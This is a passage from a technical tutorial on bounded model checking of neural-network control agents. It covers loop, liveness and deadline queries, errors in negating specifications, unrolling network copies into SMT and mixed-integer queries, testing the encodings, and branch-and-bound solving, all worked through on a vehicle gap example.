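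When a state contains a history window, only certain sequences of observations can form a loop. For the congestion controller Aurora, two states are equal only if all 30 inputs agree. Because the window shifts at each transition, a loop of two transitions must alternate between two observations (a, b, a, b and so on), and the next window starts with b. Eliyahu and colleagues use this pattern in their queries, which leaves the solver at most six numbers to choose for the whole window, three for each observation.

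The two equal states also have to lie on the same run. Hosseini and colleagues include this condition in their definition but omit it from their lasso algorithm. For each step, the algorithm computes the set of reachable non-good states, and it reports a loop if the sets for two different steps overlap. Applied to "the gap eventually falls below 3", it would compare the initial gaps, 4 to 6 metres, with the non-good gaps after one transition, 3 to 4 metres. Both sets contain 4, because one run starts at 4 metres and another reaches 4 from 6, so the algorithm would report a violation. But every run falls below 3 metres within three transitions, and none visits 4 twice.

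The formula also assumes that one good state is enough. Amir and colleagues use a stronger notion of liveness, under which good states must keep occurring forever. Suppose the vehicle has to advance again and again, so that the good states are those with u > 0, or equivalently g > 2. The run in the table starts with two good states and then stands still forever. The query above can't find it, because it requires every state to be non-good. To catch this violation, only the states in the loop should have to be non-good:

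Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ ⋁ᵢ₌₁ᵏ⁻¹ (xₖ = xᵢ ∧ ¬G(xᵢ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ))

If I = true, as in the Aurora queries, the difference disappears, since a run may start inside the loop.

### Violations that never repeat

A loop query can miss a violation no matter how large k is. If a run starts at 4 metres and the obstacle stands still, the gaps are

4, 3, 2.5, 2.25, 2.125, …

Each step halves the gap's excess over 2 metres but never reduces it to zero. The gap never falls below 2 metres, so the run violates the property, but no state occurs twice.

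Here the solver can still refute the property with the loop at 2 metres. But if the gap only has to reach "2 metres or less", the state g = 2 is good, and every non-good gap is larger than 2. Those gaps always shrink, so they can't form a loop. The loop query is then unsatisfiable at every depth, although the property is false.

This problem does not arise in a system with finitely many states, such as the three-bit register of Biere and colleagues, because every infinite run must revisit a state. Eliyahu and colleagues acknowledge that their loop query cannot detect violations without loops and leave these to future work.

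A deadline query does detect the beginning of such a run. For every n, the first n + 1 gaps in the sequence show that the gap need not reach 2 metres within n transitions. This doesn't refute the liveness property, because a run that misses one deadline can still meet a later one. For example, the run 6, 4, 3 doesn't fall below 3 metres within two transitions, but every run does by the third.

The deadline may be closer to what the engineer wants. *From Liveness to Promptness* argues that designers tend to read "eventually" as a wait with an unspecified bound, and that a liveness guarantee is often unacceptable without such a bound. For example, a vehicle would satisfy "eventually" even if it took a year to make room for an ambulance.

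### Counters and bounded liveness

Loop queries also fail if the state includes a counter. Suppose the state in the gap example included the step number as well as the gap. The run in the table would become (4, 1), (2.5, 2), (2, 3), (2, 4). The vehicle would still stand at 2 metres forever, but no two states would be equal, so the loop query would be unsatisfiable at every depth.

The video-streaming system Pensieve has such a counter among its inputs, the number of remaining video chunks, which falls by one at each transition. Ignoring the counter when comparing states would not solve the problem, because the network may choose a different resolution when the counter changes, even if everything else is the same. The loop also could not continue forever, because the video ends.

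Eliyahu and colleagues therefore introduce a formula that they call bounded liveness:

Run(x₁, …, xₖ) ∧ ¬G(xₗ) ∧ … ∧ ¬G(xₖ)

The bounded liveness query drops the loop condition and requires only the states from position l onward to be non-good. With l = 1, this is the deadline query. A larger l gives the agent time to settle before the requirement applies. For example, with l = 4 and k = 6, a run is a violation if its fourth, fifth and sixth states are all non-good, whatever happened earlier. Despite its name, bounded liveness is a safety property in Alpern and Schneider's sense, because finitely many states, six in this example, are enough to establish a violation.

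One Pensieve requirement is that the system should not stream a whole short video at the lowest resolution over a fast connection. In a non-good state, the client has at least 4 seconds of video in its buffer and recent chunks took less than 4 seconds to download, but the neural network still selects the lowest resolution.

### Requirements about what remains possible

All the properties so far concern every run, so the negation of each is that at least one run violates it. Other properties concern what is still possible after a given step. For example, an engineer might want to know whether, whatever the obstacle does in the first step, it can still act in the second so that the gap is at least 2 metres. The negation is that after some first step, every possible second step leaves a gap below 2 metres. A single run cannot establish this, because it includes only one of the possible second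 steps.

Akintunde and colleagues handle such requirements with a bounded version of computation tree logic, whose formulas can combine "on some path" with "on all paths". Their method requires each state to have a fixed, finite number b of successors. Where the negated formula contains "on all paths", the encoding creates a separate copy for each successor, so k nested occurrences produce about bᵏ copies. Applying the method to the gap example would first require replacing the continuous range of w with a few values, such as 0, 0.25 and 0.5.

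### Errors in the specification

A solver checks the formula it is given, even if that formula doesn't express what the engineer meant. Errors that make the formula unsatisfiable are especially dangerous, because the result looks like a proof.

A common error is to negate only part of a requirement. Suppose the gap g must stay above 1.4 and below 6.5 metres. The negation is "g ≤ 1.4 or g ≥ 6.5". If the engineer writes "and" instead of "or", no number satisfies the condition, and the answer is UNSAT for every network. In the aircraft study, negation changes "or" to "and". The altitude difference is safe if it is above 100 feet or below −100 feet, so it is unsafe if it is at most 100 feet and at least −100 feet.

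An engineer can also overlook one of the agent's possible actions. Aurora raises its sending rate if its output is positive, lowers it if the output is negative and maintains it if the output is zero. If the property requires Aurora to lower its rate under heavy packet loss, the negation is heavy packet loss with an output of zero or more. An engineer who wrote "output greater than zero" would miss the case where Aurora maintains its rate, which is what it does in the counterexample that Eliyahu and colleagues report for this requirement.

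Conditional requirements also need to be negated carefully. The negation of "if A, then C" is "A and not C". For the requirement "if the gap is below 2 metres, the vehicle does not advance", the bad states are those with g < 2 and u > 0. If an engineer instead writes "if g < 2, then u > 0", every state with a gap above 2 metres satisfies the condition, so the solver returns harmless states as counterexamples.

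If no run can meet the condition A, the requirement holds vacuously. Suppose the vehicle must reverse within three transitions if the gap remains at 3 metres or more. The query returns UNSAT even though the vehicle never reverses at such gaps, because it needs four states in a row with g ≥ 3 and u ≥ 0, and the fourth gap is never larger than 2.5 metres. The result would be the same whatever action was required. At depth 3 the run 6, 4, 3 still meets the condition, so this vacuity appears only as the depth grows. To detect it, the engineer can remove the part about the agent's action and run the query with the condition alone. If this query is also unsatisfiable, the original result gives no information about the agent.

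Indices are easy to confuse once there are several copies of the state. The whiRL paper, for example, unrolls a toy network with two inputs three times and numbers the inputs from 1 to 6, so inputs 1 and 2 belong to the first state and inputs 3 and 4 to the second. The transition constraint should connect input 1 to input 3, but the printed version connects each input to the next one, so input 1 is connected to input 2 of the same state. The formula is still well formed, so a solver would accept it.

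Even a correctly written property may depend on arbitrary numbers. In the Aurora queries, network conditions count as excellent if every latency gradient in the window lies between −0.01 and 0.01, every latency ratio lies between 1.00 and 1.01, and every sending ratio is exactly 1. A proof about excellent conditions therefore does not cover a state with one sending ratio of 1.001. Eliyahu and colleagues describe such constants as somewhat arbitrary. Small changes to a constant can reverse the result. At depth 4, the gap example violates "the gap stays above 1.4" but satisfies "the gap stays above 1.3".

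whiRL 2.0 can search for the tipping point so that the user doesn't have to guess it. Amir and colleagues repeatedly halve an interval of candidate values and query the solver at the midpoint. In the gap example at depth 4, a search for the smallest gap between 1 and 1.75 metres would proceed as follows:

| Limit c | Can the gap be c or less? | Remaining interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1.375 | SAT | 1 to 1.375 |
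| 1.1875 | UNSAT | 1.1875 to 1.375 |
| 1.28125 | UNSAT | 1.28125 to 1.375 |
| 1.328125 | SAT | 1.28125 to 1.328125 |

The search works because the answer changes only once as c increases. A mixed-integer solver can also compute the boundary directly. Hosseini and colleagues use one to maximise the quantity that the property limits, then compare the maximum with the limit. Minimising the gap over four states in the same way gives 1.3125 metres, so the vehicle breaks the 1.4-metre requirement by less than 9 centimetres.

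## Building one query from k copies of the network

The next step is to combine the network, the initial set, the transition relation and the negated property into one formula. Even a small agent can need hundreds of constraints, so in practice a program writes them. The procedure is mechanical, but one wrong index can change which runs the formula describes, and the solver gives no warning.

### The construction step by step

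The program receives the trained network, the bounds on the state variables, the predicates I and T, the negated property and the depth k. It then does the following:

1. For each of the k states, it creates fresh state variables and adds their bounds.
2. For each state whose action matters to the query, it creates a copy of the network, with a fresh variable for every neuron and every output.
3. In each copy, it writes an equation for every neuron's weighted sum z and a constraint h = max(0, z) for every ReLU. The copy's inputs are the variables of the corresponding state.
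4. It applies I to the first state.
5. For each pair of neighbouring states, it creates fresh variables for the environment's free choices and adds T, which relates the earlier state, the action computed from it and the later state.
6. It adds the negated property.

The weights are constants and the same in every copy, because the agent uses one fixed network throughout the run. The neuron values are variables and can differ between copies, because each copy has a different input. A network with n ReLUs therefore contributes n ReLU constraints per copy. Eight copies of the 384-neuron network in the video-streaming system Pensieve contain 3,072 neurons.

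The order of the constraints does not affect the formula's meaning, but adding the negated property last lets the engineer test the other constraints on their own and reuse them for other properties.

### The complete query for the gap example

For the property "the gap stays above 1.4 metres" at depth 4, the construction gives the query below. The variables pᵢ and qᵢ stand for the neurons h₁ and h₂ in copy i.

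| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 | State 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bounds | 0 ≤ g₁ ≤ 6 | 0 ≤ g₂ ≤ 6 | 0 ≤ g₃ ≤ 6 | 0 ≤ g₄ ≤ 6 |
| Initial set | 4 ≤ g₁ ≤ 6 | | | |
| First neuron | p₁ = max(0, g₁ − 2) | p₂ = max(0, g₂ − 2) | p₃ = max(0, g₃ − 2) | |
| Second neuron | q₁ = max(0, 2 − g₁) | q₂ = max(0, 2 − g₂) | q₃ = max(0, 2 − g₃) | |
| Action | u₁ = 0.5p₁ − 0.25q₁ | u₂ = 0.5p₂ − 0.25q₂ | u₃ = 0.5p₃ − 0.25q₃ | |
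| Disturbance | 0 ≤ w₁ ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ w₂ ≤ 0.5 | 0 ≤ w₃ ≤ 0.5 | |
| Transition | g₂ = g₁ − u₁ − w₁ | g₃ = g₂ − u₂ − w₂ | g₄ = g₃ − u₃ − w₃ | |
| Bad state | g₁ ≤ 1.4 or | g₂ ≤ 1.4 or | g₃ ≤ 1.4 or | g₄ ≤ 1.4 |

Every entry must hold at once, except in the last row, where at least one of the four must hold. The query has 16 variables: four gaps, six neuron values, three actions and three disturbances. Only g₁, w₁, w₂ and w₃ are free, and the equations determine the other twelve from them.

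Some constraints are redundant because the initial set already implies the bounds on g₁ and rules out g₁ ≤ 1.4. A program that writes the query for arbitrary systems includes them anyway, and they do no harm.

### When the last copy can be left out

The table has four states but only three copies of the network. A fourth copy would compute the action u₄, which appears nowhere else in the query, because no transition leaves the fourth state and the property concerns only the gap. The network produces some output for every gap, so adding a fourth copy would not rule out any run.

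If the property concerns the action, the query needs a copy for the last state too. Suppose the vehicle must never reverse, so the bad states are those with u < 0. At depth 3, the run 4, 2.5, 1.75 violates this requirement, because at 1.75 metres the vehicle reverses by 0.0625 metres. Without a third copy, if the program leaves u₃ out of the negated property, the solver misses this violation and returns UNSAT, since the vehicle advances at every possible first and second gap. If the program includes u₃, still without the third copy, no network constrains that variable, so the solver can give it any negative value and return SAT whatever the agent does.

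The requirements for the congestion controller Aurora all involve its output, so a query of depth k needs k copies of the network. At depth 1, the query is about a single decision. A depth-1 query about the state alone would need no copies.

### Packing the copies into one network

Most neural-network verifiers take a triple (N, P, Q) with a single network, so whiRL combines the k copies into a larger network N′. Eliyahu and colleagues describe P as requiring the first group of inputs to satisfy I and each later group to follow from the previous one according to T. For a safety property, Q requires at least one bad state.

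In the gap example, N′ has the inputs g₁ to g₄, the outputs u₁ to u₄ and eight ReLUs, because whiRL copies the network for the last state as well. The copies lie side by side with no connections between them, so only P ties them together:

P: 4 ≤ g₁ ≤ 6, and gᵢ − uᵢ − 0.5 ≤ gᵢ₊₁ ≤ gᵢ − uᵢ for i = 1, 2, 3

Q: g₁ ≤ 1.4 or g₂ ≤ 1.4 or g₃ ≤ 1.4 or g₄ ≤ 1.4

The state bounds also belong in P. P has to mention the outputs because the second gap depends on the first action, which is an output of N′. A condition on the inputs alone could specify which gaps may follow a gap of 4 metres only if the network's action at 4 metres were already known. Q is nominally the output condition, but in this example it mentions only inputs. Marabou, the solver whiRL uses, accepts this.

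If a verifier lets P mention only inputs and Q only outputs, the copies can be connected in a chain whose inputs are g₁, w₁, w₂ and w₃. The first copy computes u₁, an extra layer computes g₂ = g₁ − u₁ − w₁, and the second copy takes g₂ as its input. P limits the starting gap and the disturbances, and Q is a condition on the resulting gaps. This requires network layers that can compute the next state from the state, the action and the disturbance. For a pendulum with nonlinear dynamics, Akintunde and colleagues met this requirement by approximating the environment with a second ReLU network.

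Merging the copies has disadvantages. Roy and colleagues object that it prevents solvers from sharing bounds between copies of the same network, and that the file under verification is no longer the one the agent runs. In VNN-LIB 2.0, each copy has its own declaration, which can state that the copy is equal to an earlier one. The first transition of the gap example looks like this:

```
(declare-network copy1
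  (declare-input G1 float32 [1])
  (declare-output U1 float32 [1]))
(declare-network copy2 (equal-to copy1)
  (declare-input G2 float32 [1])
  (declare-output U2 float32 [1]))
(assert (<= G2[0] (- G1[0] U1[0])))
(assert (>= G2[0] (- G1[0] U1[0] 0.5)))
```

The operators come before their arguments, so the last line means g₂ ≥ g₁ − u₁ − 0.5. Variables in this language come only from network declarations, so the disturbance w₁ cannot have its own variable. The two inequalities express the same range of next gaps without it. g₄ also has no variable unless there is a fourth copy, but the query can replace g₄ ≤ 1.4 with g₃ − u₃ − 0.5 ≤ 1.4, which is true when the smallest possible fourth gap is bad.

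### Choosing among discrete actions

For an agent that takes the action with the largest output, the transition relation's case for action j applies if the output yⱼ is at least as large as every other output. With six actions, each case contains five comparisons.

Many networks convert their outputs into probabilities with the softmax function, which is nonlinear. The query can leave this function out, because softmax preserves the order of the outputs and the agent's choice depends only on that order.

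Ties need a decision. Suppose the gap example's two neurons were the outputs, with y₁ = h₁ standing for "advance half a metre" and y₂ = h₂ for "reverse half a metre". At exactly 2 metres, both are zero. If the agent's software resolves ties in favour of the first action, the exact encoding is

(y₁ ≥ y₂ ∧ u = 0.5) ∨ (y₂ > y₁ ∧ u = −0.5)

If both cases used strict inequalities, neither would hold at 2 metres, so the state would have no successor and the query would exclude every run through it. If both used non-strict inequalities, the solver could choose either action at 2 metres. This over-approximates the agent, so an UNSAT answer is still a proof. Non-strict inequalities are safer when the tie-breaking rule is unknown or the solver does not support strict ones.

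Outputs can also tie across a whole region of inputs, not only at isolated points. Where all neurons in the last hidden layer are inactive, each output equals its own constant, so two outputs with equal constants tie.

The pendulum agent that Akintunde and colleagues trained has two outputs, each an estimate of the future reward from one action. The agent applies a force of −1 if the first output is larger and a force of 1 if the second is larger. The encoding is split into two cases, like the one above.

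Properties can also compare outputs. "The agent chooses action j" is a conjunction, because yⱼ must be at least as large as every other output, while "the agent does not choose action j" is a disjunction, because one larger output is enough. Amir and colleagues require that Pensieve not select the highest of its six resolutions when network conditions are poor. They write this as a requirement that the largest of the other five outputs exceed the output for the highest resolution. The negation holds when the highest resolution's output is at least as large as each of the others, so a tie counts as a violation.

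Checking a property may require fewer comparisons than determining which output is largest. To show that the scheduler DeepRM never waits when its queue is full of identical jobs, Amir and colleagues compare the output for "wait" with the output for scheduling the second job. If the second job's output is always larger, "wait" cannot have the largest output, whatever the other four outputs are.

### If-then rules and alternatives

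An if-then rule "if A, then C" means "not A, or C", so any solver that supports disjunction can handle it. The rules have to cover every case. For instance, the override that makes the vehicle reverse by half a metre at gaps below 1 metre needs a new variable r for the action the vehicle actually carries out, and two rules:

(g < 1 → r = −0.5) ∧ (g ≥ 1 → r = u)

The transition then uses r instead of u. If the programmer forgets the second rule, nothing limits r at gaps of 1 metre or more. The solver can move the vehicle any distance that keeps the next gap within bounds, and the resulting trace will not depend on the network.

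In the DRLP language of Yang and colleagues, constraints on separate lines must all hold unless the user marks them as alternatives.

Some verifiers accept only a conjunction of linear conditions. The disjunction over bad states can then become k separate queries, one for each position in the run, and the original query is satisfiable if any of them is. Alternatively, one can build the disjunction into the network. The smaller of two numbers is

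min(a, b) = a − max(0, a − b)

so three extra ReLUs can compute the smallest of the four gaps. The negated property then becomes a single inequality, which requires that this smallest gap be at most 1.4.

### The mixed-integer form

A mixed-integer solver requires linear inequalities that all hold together, so a variable δ that can only be 0 or 1 has to select between a ReLU's two linear cases. Let L and U be bounds such that L ≤ z ≤ U, with L negative and U positive. The four inequalities are

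h ≥ 0,  h ≥ z,  h ≤ Uδ,  h ≤ z − L(1 − δ)

If δ = 1, the last inequality becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. Since h ≥ 0, z cannot be negative. If δ = 0, the third inequality becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0 and z cannot be positive. The value of δ therefore indicates the ReLU phase. This is called a big-M encoding, after the constants (here U and −L), which must be large enough that the third inequality has no effect when δ = 1 and the last has no effect when δ = 0.

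In the gap example, g lies between 0 and 6, so the first neuron's weighted sum g − 2 lies between −2 and 4. With L = −2 and U = 4, the inequalities are

p ≥ 0,  p ≥ g − 2,  p ≤ 4δ,  p ≤ g − 2δ

The disjunction over bad states needs one binary variable dᵢ per state:

gᵢ ≤ 1.4 + 4.6(1 − dᵢ) for i = 1, …, 4, and d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ ≥ 1

If dᵢ = 1, the gap gᵢ has to be bad. If dᵢ = 0, the inequality only requires gᵢ to be at most 6, which is true anyway. The whole query has ten binary variables, six for the ReLUs and four for the disjunction.

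| Part of the query | SMT form | Mixed-integer form |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | A choice between two linear cases | Four inequalities and a binary variable |
| "A or B" | Written directly | A binary variable for each alternative |
| Strict inequality | Available in general SMT solvers | Replaced by a non-strict one, usually with a small margin |
| Bounds | May be infinite | Finite wherever a binary variable switches an inequality |

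The constants in the mixed-integer form are a new source of error. If the programmer sets U = 1 for the first neuron, p can be at most 1. Since p is at least g − 2, no gap can be larger than 3 metres. Every run begins at 4 metres or more, so the solver returns UNSAT for any property.

Very large constants cause a different problem, because these solvers accept values that are only approximately 0 or 1. If a solver treats δ = 0.000001 as 0 and U is a million, an inactive neuron can still output 1. Large constants also tend to slow the solver down. Tighter bounds reduce both problems, and if they show that z cannot change sign, the neuron needs no binary variable. Hosseini and colleagues compute bounds on the reachable states step by step and use them to fix some of the binary variables before solving.

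The same runs exist whether the query is written for a mixed-integer solver or an SMT solver. Akintunde and colleagues used the mixed-integer solver Gurobi but saw no reason an SMT solver could not do the same job.

### Indices in whiRL's toy query

When each copy has several inputs, the transition constraints must connect each input to the same input in the next copy. Eliyahu and colleagues illustrate their construction with the toy system whose two inputs rise by at most ½ after a positive output and fall by at most ½ otherwise. The inputs lie between −1 and 1, the property is that the output is always less than 10, and the depth is 3.

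The three copies have the inputs (x₁, x₂), (x₃, x₄) and (x₅, x₆) and the outputs y₁, y₂ and y₃. The correct transition constraints are:

| Condition | First input | Second input |
|---|---|---|
| y₁ > 0 | x₁ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₁ + ½ | x₂ ≤ x₄ ≤ x₂ + ½ |
| y₁ ≤ 0 | x₁ − ½ ≤ x₃ ≤ x₁ | x₂ − ½ ≤ x₄ ≤ x₂ |
| y₂ > 0 | x₃ ≤ x₅ ≤ x₃ + ½ | x₄ ≤ x₆ ≤ x₄ + ½ |
| y₂ ≤ 0 | x₃ − ½ ≤ x₅ ≤ x₃ | x₄ − ½ ≤ x₆ ≤ x₄ |

P also contains −1 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1 for all six inputs, and Q is y₁ ≥ 10 or y₂ ≥ 10 or y₃ ≥ 10. The paper prints the upper bound on xᵢ as i instead of 1, which would allow the sixth input to be as large as 6.

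With the misprinted indices, y₁ governs the step from x₁ to x₂, and y₂ governs the step from x₂ to x₃. This excludes real runs, such as any that start from the inputs (1, 0). The output there is −6, so the printed constraint requires x₂ to lie between ½ and 1, but x₂ is 0. The misprint also allows impossible runs. No transition constraint includes x₄, x₅ or x₆, so the third state can be any point within the bounds.

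The mistake would not change the solver's answer. Bounding the network layer by layer shows that its output stays below 10 for all inputs between −1 and 1. The query is therefore UNSAT with the correct indices, with the printed ones, and even with no transition constraints.

If each state has n inputs, input j of state i has the number (i − 1)n + j, and the same input of the next state comes n places later. With a history window, values carried over to the next state move to a different input position. If Aurora's 30 inputs begin with the oldest observation and numbering starts at 1, the first input of the second state is number 31. It must equal input 4, the first statistic of the second-oldest observation in the first state. Likewise, inputs 32 to 57 must equal inputs 5 to 30, while inputs 58 to 60 are new.

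Yang and colleagues avoid most of this arithmetic by arranging the inputs as a matrix with one row per state. Their version of the toy rule compares the whole row x[i] with the whole row x[i+1], so it cannot link two inputs of the same state by accident.

### Agents with memory

A recurrent network also needs a link between its copies for the memory. In the networks that Akintunde and colleagues study, the memory m is a list of numbers that each new observation o updates:

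mₜ = max(0, A·mₜ₋₁ + B·oₜ),  m₀ = 0

The matrices A and B contain trained weights, and a third matrix turns the latest memory into the action. For a sequence of fixed length, the update can become a layer of an ordinary network, repeated once per observation with the same A and B.

An ordinary network receives all its inputs at the start, but the recurrent network uses them one by one, so the layers have to carry later observations forward until they are used. Akintunde and colleagues give two ways to do this. In "Input on Start", the first layer multiplies every observation by B, and later layers pass the products along until they are used in the memory update. In "Input on Demand", the layers pass along the raw observations and multiply each by B only when it is used. In both, the carried values have to bypass the ReLUs, which would turn negative values into zero.

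Both arrangements compute the same function but differ in size. The pendulum agent has 16 memory units and observes two numbers, the angle and the angular velocity. A waiting observation therefore takes 16 values under Input on Start and only two under Input on Demand. For eight steps, Input on Start produced 11,130 variables and 13,881 constraints, while Input on Demand produced 4,970 variables and 6,181 constraints.

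In Akintunde and colleagues' timings, Input on Demand was faster from four steps upward, and it cut the solving time of one eight-step query from 693 seconds to 0.7. At two and three steps it was slower in five of the eight queries, so the timings don't fully support their conclusion that it performs better in all cases.

Neither arrangement reuses the memory from earlier decisions. Their algorithm unrolls the network afresh for every decision, first over one observation, then over two, and so on. Eight decisions therefore require 1 + 2 + … + 8 = 36 memory updates, although the agent itself performs only eight. Hosseini and colleagues describe an agent by a function r that takes an observation and the current memory and returns an action and the new memory. Their definition leads to a more economical link between neighbouring copies:

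(aᵢ, mᵢ₊₁) = r(o(xᵢ), mᵢ)

For a recurrent network, each copy contains a single memory update and passes the resulting memory to the next copy as an input. Encoding the recurrent constraints directly in mixed-integer form reportedly reduces the query's growth in size, though the resulting queries were still often impractical to solve.

### Testing the construction

The most useful test is to fix the values in the query to those of a simulator run and check that the solver returns SAT. The simulator should use the deployed network file so that it does not share an error with the query. The engineer has to leave out the negated property unless the run violates the property.

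For the gap example, a suitable run is:

| State | Gap gᵢ | pᵢ | qᵢ | Action uᵢ | Disturbance wᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0 | 0.25 | −0.0625 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 1.3125 | | | | |

The engineer fixes the gaps and the actions, and the solver finds the remaining values. If it returns UNSAT, the query excludes something the system can do, although rounding can also cause this result. Roy and colleagues point out that networks usually run in finite-precision arithmetic, while solvers often treat them as functions of real numbers. It is therefore better to confine each recorded value to a narrow interval than to fix it exactly.

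A SAT answer shows only that the query allows this run. A query with missing constraints would allow it too, so the engineer also needs tests that should return UNSAT. One such test fixes g₁ and the three disturbances, which determine the whole run, and requires g₄ to differ from the simulated value by more than the rounding error.

| Fault | Effect on the gap query | Test that shows it |
|---|---|---|
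| All copies share the same neuron variables | No run satisfies the constraints | Fix any simulated run; UNSAT reveals the fault |
| All copies share the same phase variables | Runs in which a neuron changes phase disappear | Fix a run with a phase change; UNSAT reveals the fault |
| The query has three states instead of four | The violation in the fourth state disappears | Check a property whose first violation is at a known depth |
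| The last transition is missing | The fourth gap can take any value within bounds | Fix g₁ and the disturbances and require a different g₄; SAT reveals the fault |
| The network receives unscaled inputs | The network computes the wrong actions | Fix simulated states and actions; UNSAT reveals the fault |

In the mixed-integer form, it is easy to overlook a phase variable that the copies share by mistake. If all three copies use the same δ for the first neuron, that neuron has to be active in all three, because it is active at every starting gap. The third gap is then at least 2 metres and the fourth at least 1.5, so the query for "the gap stays above 1.4" becomes UNSAT and seems to prove a false property. The run in the table exposes the fault because the neuron becomes inactive in the third copy, but the run 4, 3, 2.5, 2.25 would not, because the neuron stays active in every copy.

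Off-by-one errors often occur in the loop that writes the transitions. With zero-based indexing, as in Python, the loop should run from 0 to k − 2. If it starts at 1, the first transition is missing and the second state no longer depends on the initial set.

Scaling errors arise because training often divides the inputs by constants. Amir and colleagues divide Pensieve's buffer size and download times by 10 seconds, so a buffer of 4 seconds enters the network as 0.4. A query that supplies 4 instead of 0.4 describes a buffer of 40 seconds.

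Suppose the vehicle's network also expected the gap divided by 10, so that its first neuron computed max(0, 10s − 2) from the scaled gap s. If the query supplied the gap in metres, the vehicle would advance 19 metres from a gap of 4. The next gap would be negative, which is outside the bounds, and the same would happen from every other starting gap. At depth 2 or more, the solver would therefore return UNSAT for every safety property that the starting states satisfy. Adding the constraint s = g/10 to each copy corrects the error.

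## Solving the query and raising the depth

Most of the constraints in the finished query are linear, and a solver can easily handle linear constraints alone, even with many thousands of variables. The ReLUs and every "or" in the query make it harder to solve, because each adds a choice between linear cases.

### Case splits and the worst case

Trying every combination of cases, as in the single-decision check of the gap example, would take far too long for all but the smallest networks. Solvers therefore try to rule out many combinations at once. They replace each undecided ReLU with a linear relaxation, a set of looser linear constraints that allow both of its phases. If the relaxed constraints have no solution, no combination of the undecided phases can satisfy the query, and the solver discards them all. If the relaxed constraints have a solution that also satisfies the original ReLU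 equations, the answer is SAT. Otherwise the solver performs a case split, picking an undecided ReLU and examining its two phases separately. Alternating between splitting and relaxing is called branch-and-bound.

In the worst case, the relaxations rule nothing out and the solver has to check every pattern. Eliyahu and colleagues point out that the maximum number of patterns rises from 2ⁿ for a network with n neurons to 2ᵏⁿ for k copies of it. The gap example has 4 patterns for one decision, 64 for three and more than a million for ten. Two copies of the 48-neuron congestion controller Aurora have 2⁹⁶, or about 8 × 10²⁸.

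Unrolling does not move a safety check into a harder complexity class. Akintunde and colleagues proved that verifying bounded safety is coNP-complete, so finding a violation is NP-complete, as it is for a single network. A proposed violation can be checked quickly, but no known method finds one quickly in every case.

The number 2ᵏⁿ is also only an upper limit, because many patterns are self-contradictory. In the gap example, the first neuron is active above 2 metres and the second below 2 metres, so except at exactly 2 metres, only two of the four patterns in each copy can occur. That leaves 8 of the 64 patterns for three copies, and the starting gaps rule out most of these.

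### The gap query at depth 4

The query for "the gap stays above 1.4 metres" has four states, three network copies and six ReLUs. Before splitting any ReLUs, the solver can calculate the values each gap can take and compare them with the point where the neurons change phase.

| Copy | Gap it receives | First neuron | Second neuron | Next gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 to 6 | Active | Inactive | g₂ = 0.5g₁ + 1 − w₁, from 2.5 to 4 |
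| 2 | 2.5 to 4 | Active | Inactive | g₃ = 0.5g₂ + 1 − w₂, from 1.75 to 3 |
| 3 | 1.75 to 3 | Undecided | Undecided | Depends on the phases |

These bounds fix four of the six ReLUs as active or inactive, which reduces the 64 patterns to 4. They also rule out three of the four alternatives in the negated property, because the first three gaps cannot be as small as 1.4 metres. Only the fourth gap, g₄, still has to be checked.

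The solver now splits on the first neuron of the third copy:

- If this neuron is active, g₃ is at least 2 and the second neuron is inactive. The next gap is g₄ = 0.5g₃ + 1 − w₃, which is at least 1.5, so this branch is UNSAT.
- If it is inactive, g₃ is at most 2 and the second neuron is active. The next gap is g₄ = 0.75g₃ + 0.5 − w₃, which can be as small as 1.3125, so this branch is SAT.

A single split therefore answers the query. Substituting the earlier equations into the one for the satisfiable branch expresses the fourth gap in terms of the four free variables:

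g₄ = 0.1875g₁ + 1.625 − 0.375w₁ − 0.75w₂ − w₃

The gap is smallest when the run starts at 4 metres and the obstacle moves at full speed in every step, which gives successive gaps of 4, 2.5, 1.75 and 1.3125 metres. The obstacle's last movement has the largest coefficient because the vehicle has had no chance to respond to it.

### Bounds that forget where the action came from

The bounds in the table are exact because they account for the action's dependence on the gap. Interval arithmetic, the simplest way to compute bounds, treats each variable as if it could take any value in its range regardless of the others. In the first step, g₁ lies between 4 and 6, u₁ between 1 and 2, and w₁ between 0 and 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore gives g₁ − u₁ − w₁ a minimum of 4 − 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 and a maximum of 6 − 1 − 0 = 5.

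Neither extreme can occur. The vehicle advances 2 metres only from a gap of 6 metres, and it advances 1 metre only from a gap of 4. The error grows when the calculation continues from these bounds:

| Gap | Exact range | Interval arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| g₂ | 2.5 to 4 | 1.5 to 5 |
| g₃ | 1.75 to 3 | 0 to 5.125 |
| g₄ | 1.3125 to 2.5 | 0 to 5.625 |

The zeros in the last column come from the bounds on the state, since the calculation itself gives negative gaps. The exact ranges narrow with each step because the vehicle advances further when the gap is larger, which brings different runs closer together. Interval arithmetic does not account for this effect and adds the uncertainty about the action to the uncertainty about the gap. The same error occurs again in the next step, which starts from a range that is already too wide.

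Loose bounds slow a solver that keeps the original equations, but they do not change its answer. With g₂ between 1.5 and 5, the neurons of the second copy are undecided as well, so 16 patterns remain instead of 4. Loose bounds also weaken the relaxation. A mixed-integer solver relaxes a ReLU by letting its phase variable δ take any value between 0 and 1. If the only known bounds on g₃ − 2 are −2 and 4, the relaxed constraints allow the first neuron to output up to 1.17 at a gap of 1.75 metres. Its true output there is 0, which is the only value the relaxation allows with the exact bounds of −0.25 and 1.

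Within the neural networks, Akintunde and colleagues compute linear bounds that preserve the dependence on the inputs. They bound the other variables in the program with interval arithmetic. They credit these bounds with making their encoding more efficient than the one from 2018, which used neither kind.

### Proofs from linear bounds

Some verifiers don't solve the constraints exactly and try to prove a property from bounds alone. For them, a loose bound can mean that they get no answer at all. A leading tool of this kind is alpha-beta-CROWN, which Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, explain for control engineers. It starts from the quantity of interest, such as g₄, and substitutes backwards through the network until it has a linear bound in terms of the inputs. If a ReLU's phase is settled, the substitution is exact. If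 its input z can range from a negative number L to a positive number U, the tool encloses the ReLU between two lines:

αz ≤ max(0, z) ≤ U(z − L)/(U − L), for any α from 0 to 1

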